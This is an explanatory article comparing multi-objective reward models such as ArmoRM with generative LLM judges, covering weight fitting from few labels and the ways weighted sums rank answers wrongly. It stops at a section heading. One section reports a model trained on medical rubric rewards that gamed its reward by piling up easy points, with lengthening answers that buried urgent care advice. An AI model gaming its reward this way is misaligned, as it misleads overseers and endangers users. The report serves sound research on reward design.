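# Multi-objective reward models compared with generative LLM judges when labels are few

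## What are multi-objective reward models and generative judges?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is meant to be higher for answers people prefer. Developers use these scores to train and compare large language models. A multi-objective reward model rates the answer on several named qualities (its objectives), such as correctness or verbosity, and combines the ratings into one number. A generative judge is a language model that writes out which of two answers is better, usually with reasons. Both are used in place of a human reader. Choosing between them is hardest when someone needs an evaluator for a new task, or for one particular person, and has only a handful to a few hundred labelled examples to adapt it with.

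### Why training needs a stand-in for people

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a score, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. These runs often take thousands or millions of batches, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). No group of people could score answers that quickly, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model on them to do the scoring.

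Human preference labels are limited and expensive. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) points out that money, time and annotators' knowledge all restrict their collection, and it uses GPT-4 to do the labelling instead. For scale, Meta reported using over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

The judgements come in two forms. For a preference pair, an annotator reads one prompt with two answers and picks the better answer. For an absolute rating, the annotator grades a single answer on a fixed scale, often once for each of several qualities. Ratings are easy to convert into preference pairs by noting which answer got the higher grade, but the conversion discards the size of the difference. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the multi-objective model ArmoRM, gives the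 example of two pairs with grades of 1 against 5 and 2 against 3, which carry the same label after conversion.

### One score per answer

The ordinary reward model is a language model with a small output layer, called a head, that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. Developers usually train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the formula gives the probability that people prefer A:

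P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the model gives A about a 73% probability of being preferred. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training lowers the average loss by widening the gap where the model's ranking matched the annotator's choice and narrowing or reversing it where it didn't.

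The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, and adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt does not change the loss. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore note in *HelpSteer2* that an answer that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Raw scores cannot be compared between models either. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting reward models, reports values of 4 to 10 units for Skywork-Reward, a single-score model, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

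An ordinary reward model also gives a single score without showing what produced it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues imagine a high score that is due 40% to an answer's helpfulness and 60% to its length. Anyone who could see that split would distrust the score.

### Several scores per answer

A multi-objective reward model has one head per objective, all on the same shared language model. Researchers usually train it by regression on absolute ratings, so each head learns to predict the grade that annotators gave for its objective, with squared error as the loss. The model that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained has five heads, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

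Ranking two answers still takes one number, so the scores need combining weights, the numbers that say how much each objective counts. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Wang, Dong and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, and left out complexity and verbosity. If answer A scores 4, 2 and 4 on those three objectives and answer B scores 3, 4 and 4, A's total is 6.0 and B's is 6.95, so B wins by 0.95. Each objective contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores. Helpfulness contributes 0.65 in favour of A, correctness 1.6 in favour of B, and coherence nothing.

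The weights can be fixed for all prompts, as these are, or vary by prompt. ArmoRM has 19 objectives and a small additional network, called a gating network, that sets the weights based on the prompt.

### A verdict in writing

One can make a generative judge by giving instructions to a capable language model. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. It instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also instructs the model to ignore the answers' order and length, though the model may not do so.

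Other judges are trained for the task. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one to follow a fixed sequence of steps in a single piece of text. The judge lists the differences between two answers, marks which of them matter, turns those into a rubric (a written list of criteria), checks both answers against each criterion, and then names a winner. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also includes judges that rate a single answer in words, and judges whose score is the probability the language model assigns to a particular verdict.

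Judges take a good deal more computation to run than reward models. A reward model processes the prompt and answer once to produce its score, and extra heads add almost no computation. A judge has to generate its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens per judgement in training. A judge can also need many more judgements. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, describes reward models as scoring each answer separately, with the higher score winning. Ten answers therefore need ten scores, whereas a judge that compares every pair needs 45 verdicts, or 90 if each pair is run in both orders as a check. Wang, Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their 8-billion-parameter model could replace GPT-4 at lower cost in many annotation jobs.

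The ranking almost reverses when the evaluators are compared by the data they need for training. A prompted judge needs no preference labels of its own because it relies on what its language model has already learned. A single-score reward model typically needs thousands of preference pairs. A multi-objective model usually needs a grade for every objective, which takes more work per answer than choosing between two answers, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues had to pool eight datasets to cover their 19 objectives. A trained judge also needs a lot of data. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 worked examples written by a much larger language model, then another 5,000 comparisons for reinforcement learning.

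### Measures and datasets

The usual measure of an evaluator is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs on which it picks the answer labelled as better. Random guessing gets 50%. The highest achievable accuracy depends on the labels, because people disagree about which answer is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70% for that reason, so 68% could be close to the best possible on one set and poor on another.

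When a prompt has more than two answers, researchers sometimes report Kendall's rank correlation (τ). It is the number of pairs the evaluator orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so if the evaluator gets five right and one wrong, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and random guessing averages 0. If there are no ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

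Three datasets come up constantly in this field:

- RewardBench is a test set. Its four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) hold 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as working code against code with a bug.
- UltraFeedback is training data: 63,967 instructions with four model-written answers each. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it.
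- HelpSteer2 is smaller and its labels come from people. It has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and at least three annotators graded every answer on the five qualities listed above.

A model fitted to UltraFeedback therefore learns to predict GPT-4's grades, which can replace human grades only to the extent that the two agree. Human annotators also disagree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the HelpSteer2 annotators reached 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence, even after heavy filtering, so a coherence head learns from much noisier labels than a helpfulness head.

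### What "few labels" can mean

Papers apply the word "few" to quantities that differ by a factor of a thousand, because the labels go to different uses.

One way to use labels is to put them in a prompt as examples, which is called few-shot prompting. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) includes a judge whose prompt has eight examples before the new case, each with a question, two answers and the correct verdict. The language model itself does not change, so the examples affect the judge only while they are in the prompt. Few-shot prompting is also used outside pairwise judging. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the prompt defines one quality and gives some examples, and the language model scores only that quality. A prompted language model can therefore produce one score per objective, as a multi-objective reward model does.

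Labels can also be used to fit the combining weights while everything else stays fixed, which is called reweighting. *JudgeProfile* (2026) illustrates the fitting step. It describes pairs of answers by 87 attributes and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to find one weight per attribute for each of a set of language-model judges. Its labels are the judges' own choices, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Human choices are harder to collect, and 87 weights would be difficult to estimate from 50 of them.

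Finally, labels can train the model itself, but "few" can then mean thousands. Wang, Dong and colleagues present HelpSteer2 as a small dataset because its ten thousand pairs are an order of magnitude fewer than in earlier collections. That doesn't help someone with forty labels from a new task. Forty target labels (labelled examples from the task, population or person in question) can fill a prompt or set a few weights. They can also train a whole model, but with billions of parameters to adjust, it may fit chance features of those forty cases.

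### Refitted weights as a few-shot baseline

A few-shot baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate evaluator should beat when both get the same few target labels. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) compares a prompted language model with a "Few-shot Baseline (SL)", a model trained by supervised learning. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split of money and the other accepts or refuses, the language model labelled outcomes correctly 91% of the time on average and the baseline 67%. On a negotiation task, the figures were 90% and 50%. The baseline's results vary very widely around these averages, though, and a model that has to learn a task from a few examples is easy to beat. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a language model would perform against a baseline that already incorporates some information about good answers.

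A frozen multi-objective scorer with refitted weights is a fairer opponent. Its heads already measure correctness, verbosity and so on, from thousands of earlier ratings, and the target labels only have to settle how much each of these counts. The fitting is simple. For each labelled pair, run the scorer once on both answers and record the difference dᵢ on every objective. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

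P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ)))

and the weights are the only unknowns in it. This is ordinary logistic regression, which takes a laptop a moment. There are five weights to fit with the HelpSteer2 objectives and 19 with ArmoRM's, if one sets a single weight per objective in place of its gating network. A new head on a language model of ArmoRM's size would have about 4,000 numbers to fit, and retraining the entire model would mean 8 billion.

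The weights need refitting because what counts as better can reverse from one source of labels to another. *JudgeProfile* reports that picking the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a preference dataset, but only 27% in another, PPE Best-of-K. The paper notes that part of this difference comes from how each dataset's answer pairs were constructed. Still, a scorer with one fixed weight on verbosity would have the wrong sign for one of the two datasets. With rates this far apart, twenty randomly drawn labels would almost always show the right direction. Detecting smaller effects, or separating qualities that rise and fall together, would take more labels.

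People can also inspect and dispute the resulting weights, such as 0.8 on correctness and 0.45 on coherence, provided the two heads score on comparable scales. But reweighting cannot add a quality that no head measures. If a user wants answers without jargon and no head tracks jargon, even indirectly, no choice of weights will favor such answers. With a prompted judge, the user can add that preference to the instructions in one sentence.

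## How does a multi-objective model turn several scores into one?

A multi-objective reward model usually combines its scores in a weighted sum. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a paper on training language models for several objectives at once, gives the common form, which uses non-negative weights that add up to one, so each weight is an objective's share of the total weight. Models differ mainly in where the weights come from, which determines how many labels it takes to change them.

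### How the weights can change the winner

Suppose a model scores two answers from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, correctness and safety. The last two columns show each answer's total under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the objectives.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
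| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.645 | 0.74 |

Answer A leads answer B by 0.20 on helpfulness and 0.05 on correctness, while B leads by 0.40 on safety. When safety has a weight of 0.2, A's leads contribute 0.10 and 0.015 and B's lead contributes 0.08, so A wins by 0.035. With the same scores but a safety weight of 0.5, A's leads contribute 0.06 and 0.01 and B's lead contributes 0.20, so B wins by 0.13.

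A small change in the weights reverses the result. If helpfulness and correctness keep their ratio of 5 to 3, B overtakes A when the weight on safety rises from 0.2 to about 0.26.

The weights matter here because each answer scores higher on at least one objective. If A had scored higher on all three, it would have won under any non-negative weights. A label on such a pair therefore gives very little information about what the weights should be, which is a problem when there are only twenty labels.

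Neither set of weights suits every prompt. The lower safety weight seems sensible for a question about algebra, and the higher one for a question about which medicines are dangerous to combine. ArmoRM, the 19-objective model from June 2024, is an attempt to set the weights separately for each prompt.

### ArmoRM's 19 scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained ArmoRM in two stages, first the heads and then the gating network. They started from a version of Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, that was already a single-score reward model. They kept all 8 billion parameters of this model, known as the backbone, frozen throughout.

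The backbone turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of 4,096 numbers, f(x, y), which come from its last layer at the final token. Each head is another list of 4,096 numbers, hᵢ. To get the score for objective i, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

rᵢ = hᵢ · f(x, y)

Training finds the hᵢ that minimize the average squared difference between rᵢ and the grades in the data. The 19 heads together have about 78,000 numbers to fit. Because the backbone never changed, Wang, Xiong and colleagues could run it over the data, save the resulting lists, and fit the heads with ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

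The grades came from eight datasets with about 585,000 rated examples in total:

- HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, supplied the same five qualities as its successor.
- UltraFeedback supplied its four grades, including instruction-following, and an overall score.
- CodeUltraFeedback supplied five objectives for programming answers: complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability.
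- BeaverTails supplied a single yes-or-no label for whether an answer is safe.
- Prometheus, Capybara and OpenOrca supplied one general quality score each.
- A small set of mathematics preferences added examples to UltraFeedback's instruction-following objective.

The datasets used different scales, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all the grades to between 0 and 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept similar objectives separate. HelpSteer's helpfulness grades came from people and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, with different instructions, so ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads. It also has five heads for code and only one for safety, which limits the distinctions any choice of weights can express.

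No training example had all 19 grades. A HelpSteer answer, for instance, has grades for HelpSteer's five objectives but none for safety. The training loss ignores the missing grades. With a frozen backbone, training amounts to 19 separate regressions, each on the examples that have the relevant grade, so someone could add a twentieth head without changing the others if they had enough grades to fit its 4,096 weights.

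Freezing the backbone also limits each head to qualities that the backbone's 4,096 numbers already represent fairly directly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues' general formula allows training the backbone along with the heads, which could in principle produce features better suited to the objectives but would take far more computation.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

The gating network, or gate, has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is f(x), the backbone's 4,096 numbers at the last token of the prompt. The backbone computes these on its way to the answer anyway, so they add no cost. The gate's last layer produces 19 numbers, z₁ to z₁₉, and a standard function called softmax turns them into weights:

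gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₉))

Softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted safety to get a large weight on prompts that could easily draw out an unsafe answer, and a small weight on requests for math help, where helpfulness should count for more. The gate has to learn these rules from preference pairs, because nobody programs them in.

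The gate takes only the prompt as input, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights, and their totals differ only because their scores differ. A dangerous answer cannot raise the weight on safety, so the prompt itself has to contain some sign that safety will matter.

### Taking verbosity out of the other scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of their objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, so longer answers tended to score higher on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. If every score favours longer answers and every weight is positive, the weighted sum favours them too. The gate cannot cancel this bias because it cannot give verbosity a negative weight.

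Their solution was to subtract some of the verbosity score from each objective before combining them:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

The number λᵢ sets the size of the verbosity penalty for objective i. Suppose one answer scores 0.70 on helpfulness and 0.60 on verbosity, and a shorter one scores 0.65 and 0.30. With λ = 0.3, the adjusted helpfulness scores are 0.52 and 0.56, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

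Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had a Spearman correlation of zero with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, is 1 if two scores put the answers in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if answers that rank higher on one score don't tend to rank higher or lower overall on the other.

The correction changes what the weights mean. Putting the adjusted scores into the weighted sum gives

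R = g₁r′₁ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉ = (g₁r₁ + … + g₁₉r₁₉) − (g₁λ₁ + … + g₁₉λ₁₉) × r(verbosity)

so the original verbosity score can end up with a negative coefficient even though every gate weight is positive. Wang, Xiong and colleagues show this happening in the documentation for the downloadable model. Their prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the answer is a short list of words. The three largest coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. It is odd that code complexity comes first on a question about vocabulary, and it is a reason for caution in reading the coefficients as explanations. The scores themselves look more reasonable in this example. Human annotators had given the answer 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and the model predicted 2.8, 2.9 and 3.5.

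A zero correlation across UltraFeedback doesn't guarantee a zero correlation elsewhere, because the link between length and quality varies between datasets. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that human grades for helpfulness and verbosity had a Pearson correlation of 0.26 in HelpSteer and only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, where the answers were about three times as long. The right penalty for one dataset may therefore be too strong or too weak for another. Each λᵢ is also the same for every prompt, including those that ask for a long, detailed answer.

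### Training the gate

In the second stage, Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the heads as well and trained the gate on preference pairs. They used the Bradley–Terry loss, but multiplied the gap between the two totals by a scaling number, β, before putting it into the formula. The scaling is necessary because ArmoRM's totals are so close together. In the example with A and B, the gap of 0.035 would give A only a 50.9% probability of being preferred without β. With β at 100, its value at the start of training, the probability is 97%. Training adjusts β along with the gate. β changes the predicted probability but doesn't affect which answer wins.

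The roughly one million pairs came from ten datasets. Six of these also appear, in some form, among the sources of the ratings, and the others include large collections of human preferences and a set of step-by-step mathematics solutions. The gate trained for 10,000 steps with 1,024 pairs in each, so it went through the data about ten times. This took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card, according to the conference version of the paper by Wang, Xiong and colleagues. Training the gate therefore takes little computing time but many labels.

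### Weights from a designer, a user or a gate

The simplest alternative to a gate is for the designer to fix the weights. For example, Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the three HelpSteer2 weights because they best separated the chosen from the rejected answers on RewardBench prompts. The weights therefore depend on labels, and a RewardBench score calculated with them is not an entirely independent test.

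The exact weights also matter less than they seem to. Human grades for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so moving some weight from one to the other would seldom change which response scores highest. Swapping the two weights, 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.8 for correctness, would be about as easy to justify.

Fixed weights can be learned instead of chosen by hand. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also trained a version of ArmoRM that learned one weight per objective and used it for every prompt, with the same preference data and verbosity correction. It scored 84.9 on RewardBench, compared with 89.0 for the version with a gate. Most of the difference came from the hard chat and reasoning sections. The comparison supports using a gate when there are a million pairs to train it on and the prompts are varied, but it provides little evidence about whether a gate would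 help on a new task with forty labels.

A designer's weights, whether chosen or learned, are the same for everyone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, object that this produces an evaluator for an average user. If two users prefer a long answer and a third prefers a short one, a single set of weights will tend to side with the two. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), lets each user choose the weights, as a vector v:

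R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂

Here r₁ is helpfulness and r₂ is verbosity, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The weight vector has a length of one, so the squares of the weights add up to one and the weights can be negative. One answer might score 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one 62 and 40. A user who chooses the weights (1, 0) cares only about helpfulness and gets the longer answer. A user who chooses (0.8, −0.6) gets the shorter one, because its total is 25.6 and the longer answer's is 20.

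Wang, Lin and colleagues never used a positive weight for verbosity in training, because helpfulness and verbosity tend to rise together and a model trained to be more helpful already becomes wordier. Their weights for helpfulness and verbosity ranged from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), where a point of verbosity lowers the combined score as much as a point of helpfulness raises it. ArmoRM's verbosity penalty addresses the same correlation, but its developers set the size of the penalty from data, whereas in DPA the user chooses it.

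In DPA, the weights also steer the language model that writes the answers. During most of the training, the language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt for each of five weight vectors. It then trained on the answer that the reward model scored highest for each vector, with the vector included in its instructions. Afterwards, a user could put a new vector in the instructions without running the reward model. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same frozen reward model to measure how helpful and how verbose another system's answers are.

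SteerLM, an earlier method, also gives users control, but through target grades instead of weights. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a multi-objective model first grades a large set of answers. A language model then trains on those answers with the grades in its prompt, so it learns to write answers with whatever grades the user asks for. Wang, Dong and colleagues asked for 4 out of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity. The HelpSteer developers had asked for 4 on all five, but in the new data a verbosity of 4 meant a much longer answer, and asking for it gave worse answers.

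With a weighted sum, verbosity is either good or bad at every length, so a user can only ask for more or less of it. With a target, a user can ask for an answer of medium length. A target may be impossible to reach, however. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a request for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Nobody can write a very helpful summary of the play in a few words, and a model trained on achievable grades may respond unpredictably. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it can rank any set of answers, even if none is very good.

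Both approaches are still in use. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a SteerLM-style model, whose prompt lists attributes and their levels, as a baseline for a newer control method. *One Model for All* (2026) puts a user's "preference vector" in the prompt and trains the language model to minimize the mean squared error between its reward scores and that vector. Despite its name, the vector is a set of targets. *Steerable Pluralism* applies the same idea to evaluating answers, with different targets for different users on HelpSteer2's five qualities.

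Setting weights or targets directly requires no labels, but the user has to know how the numbers will affect the combined score. Few people could say whether they want a weight of −0.3 or −0.6 on verbosity, though most could say which of two answers they prefer. Fitting the weights to such choices avoids this problem, and how well it works depends on how many weights there are.

### How many numbers the labels have to settle

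ArmoRM's gate is small compared with its backbone, but still far too large to train on a few labels. One can count its connections from the layer sizes:

- from the 4,096 inputs to the first hidden layer, 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,194,304;
- between the three hidden layers, 2 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 2,097,152;
- from the last hidden layer to the 19 outputs, 1,024 × 19 = 19,456.

Adding about 3,000 constants, one for each unit, brings the total to roughly 6.3 million parameters. A million pairs can train such a network reasonably well, particularly because many prompts resemble each other. Forty pairs are too few, because the gate could learn to recognize each of the forty prompts and set weights that give the right winner for it, without learning anything that applies to new prompts.

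With one fixed weight per objective, there are only 19 numbers to fit, which can be done from a few examples with some care. If there are fewer than 19 pairs, logistic regression can usually find weights that match every label, even if the labels are wrong. If 38 pairs were labelled by coin toss, there would typically be a 50% chance that some set of 19 weights, with negative ones allowed, matched every label. A perfect fit to a small set of labels is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right.

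The usual remedy is to start from reasonable weights and penalize the fit for moving away from them, so a handful of labels can shift the weights only a little. It also helps to reduce the number of weights. For example, ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads could share a weight, or the weighted sum could leave out the five code objectives when the task involves no code.

Refitting this way makes the separate verbosity correction unnecessary in principle. The correction only changes the coefficient on the original verbosity score, and a regression that allows negative weights can fit that coefficient directly. The fitted penalty may even be better, since it would reflect the new task instead of UltraFeedback. With very few labels, though, the correction is still a sensible starting point.

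Fixed weights cannot vary from prompt to prompt. A general chatbot gets questions about medicines and about algebra, and the weights should differ between them. If all the target labels come from one narrow task, such as marking short answers in biology, one set of weights may be enough. RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning, so the gate's advantage over fixed weights is probably larger there than it would be on a narrow task.

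It is also possible to keep the trained gate and fit only an adjustment to it. Each objective gets a multiplier uᵢ, and the total becomes

R = u₁g₁(x)r′₁ + … + u₁₉g₁₉(x)r′₁₉

If every uᵢ is 1, this is the original ArmoRM. A user who cares unusually strongly about honesty would get a multiplier above 1 on the honesty score, and the gate would still shift the weights between medical and mathematical prompts. There are again 19 unknowns, and ordinary logistic regression can still fit them because the gate's weights and the scores are already known for every labelled pair.

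## When does a weighted sum rank answers wrongly?

A weighted sum lets a gain on any objective make up for a loss on any other. That is often reasonable, but it can rank the worse answer first even when every individual score is accurate.

Most of the recent work on this problem concerns rubrics. A language model checks an answer against each criterion in the rubric, and a formula adds up the points for the criteria it meets. This is a multi-objective reward in which the criteria are the objectives, the points are the combining weights, and the scores come from a generative judge instead of from heads. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

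R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion i, and 0 if not. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and a total below 0 counts as 0. ArmoRM also adds weighted scores, so most of the failures below can affect it too, even though its gate adjusts the weights to each prompt.

### Easy points can outweigh a critical mistake

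Suppose someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 4 points for telling them to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for telling them to rest, to note when the pain began and to see their doctor afterwards. An answer that includes everything except the ambulance gets 6 of the 10 points, or 0.6. An answer that only tells them to call an ambulance gets 0.4.

Training on such a reward can make the problem worse, because the language model learns to collect the easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with a weighted-sum reward. Coverage, the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. Appropriateness, the score on separate criteria written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. The trained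 model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

Even before any training, the reward favored naming relevant items over giving important advice. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording the answer changed it.

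The proposed remedy is conjunctive grouping, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. In the heart attack example, the ambulance and rest could form one group worth 6 points, and the other two criteria a group worth 4. The answer without the ambulance then drops from 0.6 to 0.4. An answer that covers only the ambulance and rest still gets 0.6, so it now ranks above the answer it tied with under the plain sum. But the answer that mentions only the ambulance drops to 0 because it fails both groups. Grouping makes it harder to collect easy points separately, but it doesn't guarantee that the critical criterion decides the ranking.

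*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several rewards built from the same medical rubrics:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
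| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for a whole group. Most of the improvement came from the grouping, and the clauses helped only slightly. Shorter answers and the different weights tried made almost no difference, but other weights might still help. In the heart attack example, any weight above 6 on the ambulance would put the right answer first.

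In the last row, the judge that read the whole rubric and gave one score did about as well as the rewritten groups, so a generative judge can sometimes combine the criteria itself. On science questions, however, the single score recovered at most 3.2 points of lost appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The groups' scores still add together, so extra material still raises the reward. The model's answers averaged 9,800 characters after training on the rewritten groups, up from 3,000 before. A language model applied the doctors' criteria, so the results do not directly show what doctors would think of the answers.

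A stricter remedy is to make some criteria essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more essential criteria. This fixes the original example, because the answer without the ambulance gets 0 and the bare instruction to call one keeps its 0.4. However, a single wrong verdict on an essential criterion can reduce a good answer's score to zero.

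### Some balanced answers cannot win under any weights

Suppose answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.45 on both. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, at least one weight is 0.5 or more, so A or B gets a weighted sum of at least 0.5. C always gets 0.45, so it never ranks first. Yet someone who needs an answer that is both helpful and safe may well prefer C.

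This also causes trouble when fitting weights to labels. If a person prefers C to both A and B, no non-negative weights can match both choices. Logistic regression can match them only by making both weights negative, which penalizes helpfulness and safety.

In optimization, an answer is Pareto-optimal if no other answer is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three answers here are Pareto-optimal, but C lies inside the straight line between A and B. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a weighted sum can reach only the part of the Pareto front that bulges outward.

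Worst-case scoring ranks each answer by its lowest score. A and B get 0 and C gets 0.45, so C wins. A more flexible version, called Tchebycheff scoring, measures how far each score falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of 1 and equal weights of 0.5, C's largest weighted shortfall is 0.275, compared with 0.5 for A and B, so C wins again. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, A wins, so the user's priorities still affect the ranking.

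Ranking answers by their lowest score ignores their other scores. An answer with scores of (0.45, 0.45) beats one with (0.44, 1), though few people would prefer the first. The lowest score may also be for an objective that is irrelevant to the prompt, such as ArmoRM's code readability objective on a question about vocabulary.

There are compromises between the two rules. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, uses the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. It gives 0 to A and B and 0.45 to C, but 0.66 to the answer with (0.44, 1). *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a formula with an adjustable smoothing number μ:

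S = −μ log[exp(w₁(z − r₁)/μ) + … + exp(wₖ(z − rₖ)/μ)]

Here z is the ideal score. As μ approaches zero, the ranking approaches the worst-case ranking, and as μ becomes very large, it approaches the weighted-sum ranking. With equal weights, C beats A and B when μ is below about 1.24 and loses above that. Smoothing also makes training easier. According to the survey, the maximum in Tchebycheff scoring has sharp corners, and halving the remaining error can take about four times as many steps. This slowdown applies to training a model, since finding the lowest of a few scores is trivial.

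The evidence from language models is modest. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) used worst-case weights while a model was writing. The method samples 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, predicts every objective's final score, and picks a continuation after putting more weight on the objectives that are doing worst. GPT-4o rated the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower of the two for the original model's answer. The method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. With 1,024 test prompts, chance could produce a gap that small.

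In another test, Son and colleagues used five of ArmoRM's heads as objectives. Equal weights improved the other scores but reduced safety, while worst-case weights raised it. Worst-case scoring is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but it needs an accurate score for every objective. It also became less effective as the number of objectives increased to ten, although it still did better than equal weights.

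Other results are mixed. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested both rules in simple simulated environments. Tchebycheff scoring worked better in one experiment and a weighted sum in the other. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which improves the software around AI agents, points out that the theoretical advantage matters only if the objectives conflict. In one of its tests, a single candidate was best on both objectives. A case like A, B and C should therefore be rare when objectives are closely correlated, as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2.

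### Equal weights do not mean equal influence

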